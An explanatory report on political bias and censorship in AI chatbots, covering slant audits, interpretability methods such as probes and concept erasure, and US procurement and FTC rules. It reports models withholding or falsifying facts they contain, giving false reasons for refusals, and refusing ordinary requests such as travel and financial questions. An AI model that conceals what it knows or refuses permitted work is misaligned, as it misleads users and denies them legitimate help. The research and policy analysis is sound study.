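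OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always presented both sides. The share was 50% for Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative.

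The word limit probably affected these results. Thirty words fit one argument or two compressed ones, so a model that would normally add the other side in a second paragraph has no room to do so. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, though Schaul asked every question five times and the shares remained fairly stable.

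Schaul reused questions from Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, who had allowed longer answers and let the public judge them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

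Agreement between the parties matters because a complaint from one side alone might only reflect that side's position. The survey still measures perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one party, although most of the questions involved values as well as facts. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans. Much of the lean was therefore easy to change, which would be surprising if someone had deliberately and firmly trained it in.

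### The companies' own measurements

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each phrased in five ways that range from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
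- covering one side more than the other
- declining a political question without good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

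OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure and Schaul's 80% have different denominators, since most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The remaining difference must come from the models, the questions and the definition of bias.

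Anthropic uses a form of the twin design. It asks a model for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay supporting each party's health policy, and checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. Llama 4 scored lowest, at 66%. In 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

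The table sets this test beside Schaul's for the four developers that appear in both, though the model versions differ.

| Developer | Short answers with left-leaning arguments only | Even-handedness on paired requests |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |

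The order is the same in both columns, and the survey also put Google and OpenAI at opposite ends, but the figures differ greatly in size. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request, yet recommend the left-wing policy whenever a user asked for its view. Such a model would do well on most of Anthropic's pairs and badly on Schaul's questions.

Anthropic also ran the Claude models with a system prompt that included instructions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions.

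### Why every slant score needs a midpoint

A slant score measures distance from a reference standard, the point the auditor treats as neutral. Each of these tests uses a different standard. Schaul uses an answer that presents both sides. The survey uses what Americans perceive as neutral, OpenAI uses its own published rules and reference answers, and Anthropic uses equal help for opposing requests. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compares ChatGPT with the average American.

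A model that supports C's claim to territory T in half its answers and D's claim in the other half has zero slant by the standard of equal space. If 90% of people in C and 10% of people in D think T belongs to C, the model leans 40 points towards D compared with public opinion in C, and 40 points towards C compared with public opinion in D.

Real questions have the same problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support, so they were to the left of public opinion. A model that gave both sides equal space would also be to the left of public opinion, but by less. Because Gemini tended to present both sides, it offered an argument for conquering foreign territory for its resources, which no other model did. Someone who thinks this question has only one reasonable answer would call Gemini's reply a distortion. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning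 positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so including them for balance could make an answer less accurate.

The measured slant also depends on where the grader places the political center. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader with that tendency would report a left-wing slant in a balanced answer.

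Agreement between graders doesn't remove this difficulty, since two models can share the same midpoint. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most on pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs as even-handed.

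Auditors can avoid choosing a midpoint if they measure only differences. When a model's score moves from x to y on the same test, the midpoint m cancels out:

(y − m) − (x − m) = y − x

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes to test whether seven chatbots had shifted as politics in Washington changed, and found that only Grok had done so noticeably. The same cancellation occurs when auditors compare models with each other or one model across languages, as Waight and colleagues did with questions about China's government. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. The results varied with the model's region of origin and the language used, and American models differed from one another on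 progressive values.

Comparing two models, versions or languages can show that they differ, but not which is closer to fair treatment. A shift to the right could be a new bias or the correction of an old one, and telling which again requires deciding where the political midpoint is.

### Patterns that suggest a deliberate rule

A sudden change of behaviour at the edge of one subject is a reason to suspect a rule, because general caution and the overall mix of training text usually have more gradual effects. For example, when Liu and colleagues asked Doubao only to classify requests, it refused 61 of the 72 tasks about political organising in China and one of the other 360 political tasks. Grok is a less certain example. Its one-sided answers leaned left more often than right, but on trans rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Elon Musk's. The Decoder infers that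 someone intervened, which is plausible, but with so many topics in the test, one is likely to stand out even without intervention.

Models can also refuse requests that nobody meant to block. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong are nearby. A guideline against tourism there seems unlikely. The refusal could have come from a crude keyword rule, or from the model having learned to avoid anything connected with Mao.

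Identical wording is another sign. Pan and Xu could identify refusals largely by keyword because certain phrases recurred, such as ChatGLM's apology that it could "only provide objective information". A sentence repeated word for word probably came from repeated training examples or a filter's template, which someone wrote or approved. Alibaba's service for Qwen sometimes returned an error code for failed data inspection. This is stronger evidence because it reveals a separate filter. But a template doesn't reveal the instruction that triggers it. A refusal's explanation can also be false, as with the policy on political figures that Claude Sonnet 4 cited but didn't follow.

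Unequal treatment of twin requests is the strongest of these signs because it rules out both general caution and differences in the task, but it doesn't prove intent. American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, and no rule published by their developers explains this. The models might have learned from ordinary text that political activity in China is dangerous, or a developer might have told annotators to treat China as sensitive, and either would produce the same answers.

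Some invented numbers show how far such evidence can go. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a deliberate rule about T. Unequal treatment of twin requests would appear in 90% of models with such a rule and 30% of models without one. After finding it, the auditor should raise the probability to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the model also repeats a stock sentence about T, and 50% of models with a rule do this but only 5% of those without, the probability rises to about 88% if the two signs are independent. They may well not be, because one batch of copied training data could produce both. The result also depends heavily on how often models without a rule show the same pattern, which nobody has measured.

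Auditors can also miss a deliberate aim. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, yet Schaul found that Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. An auditor who saw only these answers would have guessed Gab's intention wrongly.

Written rules can supply some of the missing evidence. China requires developers to exclude content that undermines national unity or incites subversion, and Chinese models refuse ordinary political requests mainly when they concern China. Together, the rule and the refusals make a deliberate constraint much more likely than either would alone. OpenAI's published rules, by contrast, call for balance on contested questions, so GPT-5.5's one-sided answers look more like a failure to follow the rules than a result of them, unless the company's annotators worked from different instructions.

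## Looking inside models to find where a constraint sits

The Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist might never have learned who he was, or its developer might have trained it not to say. Auditors who can only send prompts find these two explanations hard to tell apart. Anyone who has the weights can also compare the model with earlier versions, run it away from the company's servers, and inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

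### Not knowing and not saying

Suppose that country D administers territory T, but two developers in country C want their models to answer that C does. The first developer deletes every page that mentions D's administration from the bulk text. The second keeps those pages and adds a fact rule to the annotation guideline. Both models answer "C", but the second model's weights probably still contain the correct answer, which the first model never learned.

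A single correct answer can show that a model contains a fact, if the answer is too specific to be a guess. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models usually gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong but occasionally gave correct ones, and could often identify their own false answers as false, so the models contained facts that they mostly withheld. Repeated failure to answer correctly is less conclusive, because the model may lack the fact or its training may have suppressed it thoroughly.

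Researchers also look for political knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers that represent a prompt at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of the prompt from those numbers. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on nine open-weight models, using 24 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and 24 matched controls. Every probe separated the two sets perfectly.

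A probe's success at separating politically sensitive prompts from others is weak evidence of a political rule, because probes separated food from technology just as well. In Qwen3-8B they reached 100% even when Frank assigned the labels at random, since 4,096 numbers per prompt offer many ways to divide 48 prompts. A better test trains the probe on five political topics and tries it on a sixth. Eight models scored between 94% and 100% on this test, so they represent political sensitivity in general. But a model can recognise a sensitive subject without having a constraint on it. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was one of the eight, at 99%, and the Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B also detected the sensitive subjects but refused none of the English questions.

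### A test for telling safety from politics

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, published in November 2025 by Neemesh Yadav, Francesco Ortu and colleagues, examines whether models refuse political requests to avoid harm or to avoid politics. The researchers removed the politics from the requests and checked whether the models still refused.

The researchers built a dataset of 3,600 requests. Half began as tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, either under its own rules or at a government's request. The other half began as a public collection of prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, which the researchers adapted to six countries, including the United States, Russia and Israel. One request is for a plan to help American protesters regroup if the authorities detain their leaders. Another is for evidence that Turkey's president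 has lied to Western Muslims. A version of DeepSeek-R1 did the rewriting, so its own constraints may have affected the wording.

GPT-4o then sorted seven models' answers into complete refusals, partial refusals, full answers and failures, such as nonsense. The refusal rate is the share of complete refusals, excluding failures.

Yadav and colleagues removed the politics in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o extracted the topic of each request and put it into a fixed question, "Can you answer questions about…?" The question contains no harmful request, so they counted any refusal to answer it as censorship.

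The second way leaves the request alone and changes the activations, using a method called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. A prompt's activations place it at a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If political prompts lie, on average, in a different place from other prompts, a straight boundary can partly separate the two groups. LEACE moves the points until the two averages coincide. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, derives the formula that does this with the smallest possible change. For a yes-or-no concept such as "political", it is

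LEACE(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the prompt's activations, μ is the average over all prompts, and Σ measures how the activations vary together. Working from the right, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the space so that every direction has the same spread. P then keeps only the direction in which the two groups differ, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes only that difference.

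In a toy model with only two activations and no need for rescaling, political prompts average (3, 1), an equal number of other prompts average (1, 1), and the overall average is (2, 1). LEACE sets the first activation to 2 for every prompt, so that activation no longer carries information about politics, and leaves the second unchanged. For example, a political prompt at (3.4, 0.7) moves to (2, 0.7).

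Traces of the concept can survive in a real model. A curved boundary might still separate the groups, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some straight-line scores can still be informative even when the groups' averages are equal.

Yadav and colleagues fitted LEACE on 150 of their political requests and 150 requests about non-political taboos. To check the erasure, they used a classifier that had identified the political requests with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 46% in OLMo and 35% in Llama 3.1, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the refusal rates.

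| Model | Original requests | Reworded requests | Original requests after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | Not tested |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | Not tested |

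The researchers conclude that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 actively apply censorship policies, because these two kept the largest share of their refusals after the rewording. They also call Llama 3.1 highly sensitive to politics, since erasing that concept cut its refusal rate by 48 percentage points.

The finding about rewording is weak for Llama 3.1. The model failed to give a usable reply to 87% of the reworded questions, so its 26.7% refusal rate is based on only about 460 usable replies. Refusals made up only 3.5% of all 3,600 replies, a smaller share than for Qwen or GPT-4o.

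The two tests also use opposite criteria for political censorship. The sign is a fall in refusals with LEACE, but the refusals that remain with rewording. Llama 3.3 is the clearest example, because its refusal rate fell from 32.5% to 0.9%. That drop would mean nearly all its refusals were political by the first standard, but that it hardly censors at all by the second. Any model that refused some of the original requests would therefore count as censoring by one standard or the other, whether its refusals fell or remained.

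Control experiments could count against the inference more directly. One would reword harmful but non-political requests in the same way, for example by replacing a request for a bomb recipe with "Can you answer questions about explosives?", which is much easier to accept. If refusals fell as much as they did for political requests, the drop would reflect the milder task rather than the removal of political content. For LEACE, the equivalent control would erase an unrelated concept, such as formality. A similar drop would suggest that disturbing the activations weakens refusals in general. The researchers report neither control, and they don't say how many answers became nonsense after erasure.

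Another difficulty is that the political and taboo requests differ in more than politics. Many political requests name a country or leader, for example, and LEACE erases whatever distinguishes the two sets on average. Even OLMo, which the researchers describe as relatively insensitive to politics, lost more than half of its refusals after the erasure.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) avoids some of these problems by testing well-documented criticisms of China, which a model has little safety reason to reject. Erasing politics and nothing else would be a good test if the controls held. It would also need to be run on the models under most suspicion, since the researchers ran LEACE on two small American models and no Chinese ones.

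### Before and after post-training

Developers of open-weight models often release the base model, trained only on bulk text, along with the assistant built from it. If only the assistant has unusual activations when someone asks about a particular topic, the cause is probably post-training, which includes fine-tuning and preference training.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which should cancel the general differences between the two. They then measured how far apart the models still were on 518 groups of new prompts. A large remaining gap means the suspect model processes those prompts in a way the ordinary ones didn't reveal.

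For politically sensitive prompts about China, the gap in Qwen2.5-7B was 4.3 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on one measure and 5.0 on the other. Anything over 1.645 would fall in the top 5%. DeepSeek-7B scored 1.8 on one measure and 0.9 on the other, which is weak evidence at best. A control using the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 showed no such peak. Models in which researchers had planted a hidden behaviour scored between 7 and 205 on the measure on which Qwen scored 5.0.

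So something in Qwen's post-training seems to treat these subjects differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports an internal feature tied to alignment with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and in a DeepSeek model. However, comparing finished models doesn't show whether such a feature comes from post-training or from the bulk text the models were trained on earlier.

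Naseh and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 with related models. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 met with a refusal or a stock pro-China answer, then gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 responded the same way to 13.4% of them, and six smaller models distilled from R1 did so on at most 0.3%. The researchers had selected the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the contrast. But R1 also censored heavily on 2,880 new questions, including every question in 66 of the 96 categories. R1 therefore probably acquired much of its constraint during its own later training, and most of that constraint didn't carry over to the distilled models.

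Post-training can add a constraint like this with very few examples. When Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, a Qwen model trained on the mix gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed close to those of a version trained without the censored answers. The clause about T could easily produce 30 such examples.

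### The downloaded model and the hosted service

R1 still gives its stock answers when people run it privately, so that constraint is in the weights. If the same model answers a question through one route but refuses it through another, the refusal must come from something other than the weights, such as a filter on the server.

Researchers testing models on company reports found such a case by accident. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 financial questions as "high risk" when the researchers sent them through the service of its developer, Moonshot. It answered all 20 when they sent identical requests through an intermediary that used the same Moonshot servers. The intermediary must have avoided a check that applied to direct requests, or changed some setting.

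The same researchers found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the revenue and business of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned drinks company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's service returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which, like the error code from Alibaba's service, suggests a filter separate from the model. The filter is probably crude, since it blocked revenue questions because of a quotation, and a developer is unlikely to have wanted to hide Moutai's revenue.

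These refusals would look like the model's own to someone who tested only the hosted service, and wouldn't appear at all in tests of the downloaded weights. Auditors therefore need to report how they accessed the model. Naseh and colleagues, for instance, ran V3 through Microsoft's cloud, so their figure of 13.4% leaves out anything DeepSeek's own servers would have blocked.

### The reasoning and the final answer

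DeepSeek's R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model plainly had access to it. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such omissions by asking R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on 646 topics that China had censored. The service blocked 12 (1.9%), returning an error or an empty reply. In another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the final answer contained none.

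Neither happened with 20 harmless topics used for comparison. Twenty is a small number, though. If harmless topics lost their keywords 11% of the time too, the chance of seeing no such case in 20 would be

0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10

The difference in how many keywords survived across all the answers was statistically significant, so the suppression is probably real even if its size is uncertain. The 11% could also be too high or too low because an answer can discuss a topic without repeating the prompt's words, or keep the keywords but drop the main fact.

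R1 gives no reasoning to compare on many sensitive questions. Of the 10,030 censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected, 97.3% were stock positive statements about China and the rest were refusals, all with an empty reasoning section. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that distilled Qwen versions of R1 skipped their reasoning without using a refusal phrase in more than 44% of answers to sensitive prompts. Naseh and colleagues found a far lower rate in distilled models, 0.3%, partly because they counted only refusals and stock answers. The two sets of prompts also differed.

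An empty reasoning section is a useful warning sign, but it probably doesn't cause the refusal. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that 96% of the refusals by a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 came with an empty reasoning section. Yet when the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on 100 queries, it refused only three. The model may have learned both behaviors from the same training examples. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model trained on censored answers about Taiwan also began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions, which supports this explanation.

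### Closed models, side effects and missing authors

These methods work best on models whose developers disclose the most. Yadav and colleagues could test GPT-4o with reworded questions, but they couldn't erase a concept from it because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. Outsiders also can't compare GPT-4o with a base version or run it outside the company's servers. Chinese developers release many open-weight models, so they get more of this scrutiny than OpenAI or Anthropic, which by itself skews the set of located constraints toward Chinese models.

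Erasing a concept can also damage what a researcher is trying to measure. LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter that Yadav and colleagues included, produced nothing usable after LEACE. Frank used a related method to remove the political direction from Qwen3-8B's activations, and the model replaced the Tiananmen protests with Pearl Harbor. It named the wrong event in 39% of its answers and the wrong date in another 20%, and only 1% were accurate. The procedure probably caused these errors, but a researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that Qwen3-8B had never learned about Tiananmen. In three other models, Frank found no such substitutions, but the share of accurate answers rose only from 47% to 53%, a gain of two answers out of 32.

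Finer searches can find a component that contributes to a constraint without locating the whole constraint. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, traced part of the path from detecting a sensitive subject to refusing it. In Qwen3-8B, a signal of political sensitivity forms around layers 15 and 16. One small component in layer 17 then passes it on, and later components strengthen it. Disabling that component weakened five of the six later ones tested. But in Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent component left refusals unchanged at 30 out of 30.

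Finding exactly where a constraint sits in a model doesn't show who put it there. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training. Knowing the model's country of origin doesn't settle this either because, as Liu and colleagues point out, country of origin combines regulation with differences in training data, model design and developers' choices.

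A filter on a company's server is the easiest constraint to attribute, since the company must have installed or allowed it. But DeepSeek's error message doesn't show who decided that a quotation from Xi was a risk. China's service standard doesn't show this either, since providers choose their own keywords.

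## American rules on neutrality and undisclosed steering

Researchers who find a political constraint in a model's weights usually can't tell who put it there. A large customer can ask the developer before buying, and a consumer protection agency can act against a developer that hid the constraint from the public. The US government set rules for its own AI purchases in 2025, and in July 2026 its consumer protection agency proposed treating hidden political steering as deception. Both measures treat deliberate political shaping as a defect, whereas China's written standards require some of it.

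### What agencies must ask before they buy

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply them. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, and his memorandum is known as M-26-04. The principles are:

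- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

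Under the first principle, a model should say who administers territory T. The second would bar a developer from telling annotators to prefer the answer that says C has the better claim, unless users could easily see that judgment.

Vought sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency may decide that it needs more. It can then ask about:

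- system prompts, especially instructions for questions where the information is contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the vendor's bias tests and their results, for example on pairs of political prompts
- any training outside the United States, and the country where it happened
- any change made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government
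- any fine-tuning or filters that a reseller has added

The question about other governments' rules would cover a model adjusted to meet the standards of China or of an American state. The list does not include annotation guidelines. An agency could still request them, because the list only gives examples, but a vendor might answer every listed question honestly without mentioning the clause about T.

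Vought also says that agencies should, where practicable, avoid forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. Without the weights, an agency can't compare a model with its base version or examine its activations, so it has to rely on the vendor's documents and its own audits. If the vendor is a reseller, it may know little about how the developer trained the model. National security systems are exempt, and agencies need only do their own checks before using free open-source models. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

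### From the developer's intent to the model's behaviour

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to the department's contracting officers with a standard contract clause attached. The letter repeats Vought's definition of neutrality, but the clause defines it differently, requiring that an AI system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default.

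Vought's ban on encoding judgments applies only to what the developer intended, while the Energy Department's definition depends on what the model does, so the two treat inherited constraints differently. A model that favours C only because it learned from web text shaped by C's government breaks the Energy Department's clause, even though nobody intentionally encoded a judgment. The clause allows a particular perspective only when the user asks for it, so disclosing a slant is not enough.

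A ban on disfavouring any viewpoint can conflict with truth-seeking. Some people sincerely believe a false account of an election, and a model that gives the correct result disfavours their view. The clause and Anthropic's published traits both require accuracy and neutrality without ranking them.

Contractors must test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible, and check compliance again each year. They must correct any systematic bias that the department identifies, at their own expense. If a contractor doesn't fix a serious breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause doesn't define a midpoint, which every measure of slant needs, so the test results depend heavily on who writes the questions. The letter excludes management and operating contracts, which cover most of the department's national laboratories, because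 applying the policy to research is complicated.

The Pentagon followed in October with a memorandum to military buyers. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that it includes templates for choosing disclosure requirements, soliciting bids and writing the contract. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the contract language to the risk, so two military offices could buy the same model and ask very different questions about its training.

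### The argument that hidden steering is deception

These rules cover only what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices across the economy, and its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply that power to AI companies. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

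According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, the FTC holds that AI companies have promised in their advertising, openly or by implication, to give the best answer their technology and resources allow. Its examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, reply that encyclopedias have promised far more. In 1922, the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias of any kind, while OpenAI says only that it is "working hard" to make its systems more reliable.

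The FTC then reasons that consumers who hear such promises expect accurate answers and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim, but it offers little evidence of this. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by three civil liberties and technology groups, including EFF, adds that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data. In the American survey described earlier, people of both parties did perceive a slant in most models, but they could notice a slant when comparing two answers without knowing that a company had put it there.

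Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's view that companies are "likely to deceive" if they steer a model towards unexpected objectives without adequate disclaimers. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC is not targeting ordinary hallucinations, meaning false answers that come from technical limits. To show that steering affects what people do, the FTC cites a figure from a *Forbes* column that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers any further.

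A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The disclosure has to be clear and prominent, so a line buried in the terms of service isn't enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. The developer of a model that always calls T part of C could keep the clause if it told users plainly that the model presents C's position.

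The table applies the three texts to the clause about T, assuming that a preference for C counts as an ideological judgment.

| Case | M-26-04 | Energy Department clause | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hides the clause about T | Breach of neutrality, because the developer acted on purpose | Breach, because the default answer favours C | Probably deceptive if the company promises accuracy |
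| The developer tells users about the clause prominently | Allowed under the neutrality principle | Still a breach, unless the user asks for C's view | Probably not deceptive |
| The model learned to favour C from web text, without any rule | Probably no breach of neutrality | Breach if the lean is systematic | Probably not covered, because nobody steered the model |
| The model names the wrong country through an ordinary error | A question of truth-seeking, not neutrality | The contractor must correct repeated errors | Not covered |

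The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, supports the proposal but wants it to cover some inherited constraints as well. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks the FTC to make companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial state. FDD argues that this wouldn't require anyone to judge whether the foreign source is right. However, someone would still have to decide which states are adversaries, and developers can't easily trace an answer to particular pages in their bulk training text.

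The FTC accepted comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### The dispute with Colorado

The proposal comes from Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on the same day that Vought issued M-26-04. The order told the FTC to explain how section 5 applies when a state requires changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It names Colorado, whose original AI law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI challenged that law in court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. A federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law, and in May the legislature replaced it with a revised version that takes effect in January 2027. According to PPC Land, the FTC thinks the revised law raises many of the same concerns.

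The FTC worries that a developer liable for discriminatory results will alter accurate outputs to make results more equal across groups. It says a developer that does this quietly while advertising accuracy deceives its customers, even if it was trying to obey state law. It also argues that the federal ban on deception overrides any state law that requires deception.

Whether such a change makes a system less accurate depends on what the system is supposed to predict. Suppose a hiring tool learns from the decisions of managers who underrated women. Raising women's scores makes the tool worse at predicting whom those managers would have hired, but may make it better at predicting who would do the job well. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC accuses the FTC of falsely treating any attempt to reduce discrimination as a loss of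 accuracy. The FTC's position is stronger where the groups actually differ in the outcome the tool should predict, because equalising the scores would then introduce errors.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC has also misdescribed the revised law. The law covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, housing and loans. Developers must supply documentation, and organisations that use the systems must notify the people affected. The law also divides responsibility when someone sues under existing discrimination law, but none of these provisions requires a company to mislead anyone.

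The FTC's own remedy, disclosure, weakens its argument that federal law overrides Colorado's. A federal law implicitly overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. A company that adjusted its model for Colorado and told its customers so would obey both laws. The FTC would need to find a state law that required the adjustment and barred the company from disclosing it, or show that the state law obstructed Congress's aims in some other way.

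Opponents of state regulation are divided over the proposal. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state laws and agrees that Colorado went too far (Purnell and Thierer, 2026, *Comments of the R Street Institute*). But it says the FTC confuses a state forcing an ideology on developers with a developer choosing one. It regards the developer's choice as protected speech, like the political values in a video game.

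### Free speech and the Commission's best reply

The main precedent for that view is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Texas had defended a law on social media moderation partly by arguing that platforms' feeds were skewed against conservatives. The Court answered that it is not the government's job to decide how private expression should be balanced. Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC can't correct a slant in chatbots either, even in the name of consumer protection, because policing a claim of objectivity requires judging what is objective. They recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have required evaluating the news itself.

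*Moody* concerned feeds of posts written by other people, so applying it to text that a model generates extends the ruling. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF support the extension by citing an earlier ruling that gave full protection to video games, whose content also varies with what the user does. They also argue that if an agency told every newspaper to stop putting an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy or else print a prominent disclaimer, few Americans would accept that as ordinary consumer protection.

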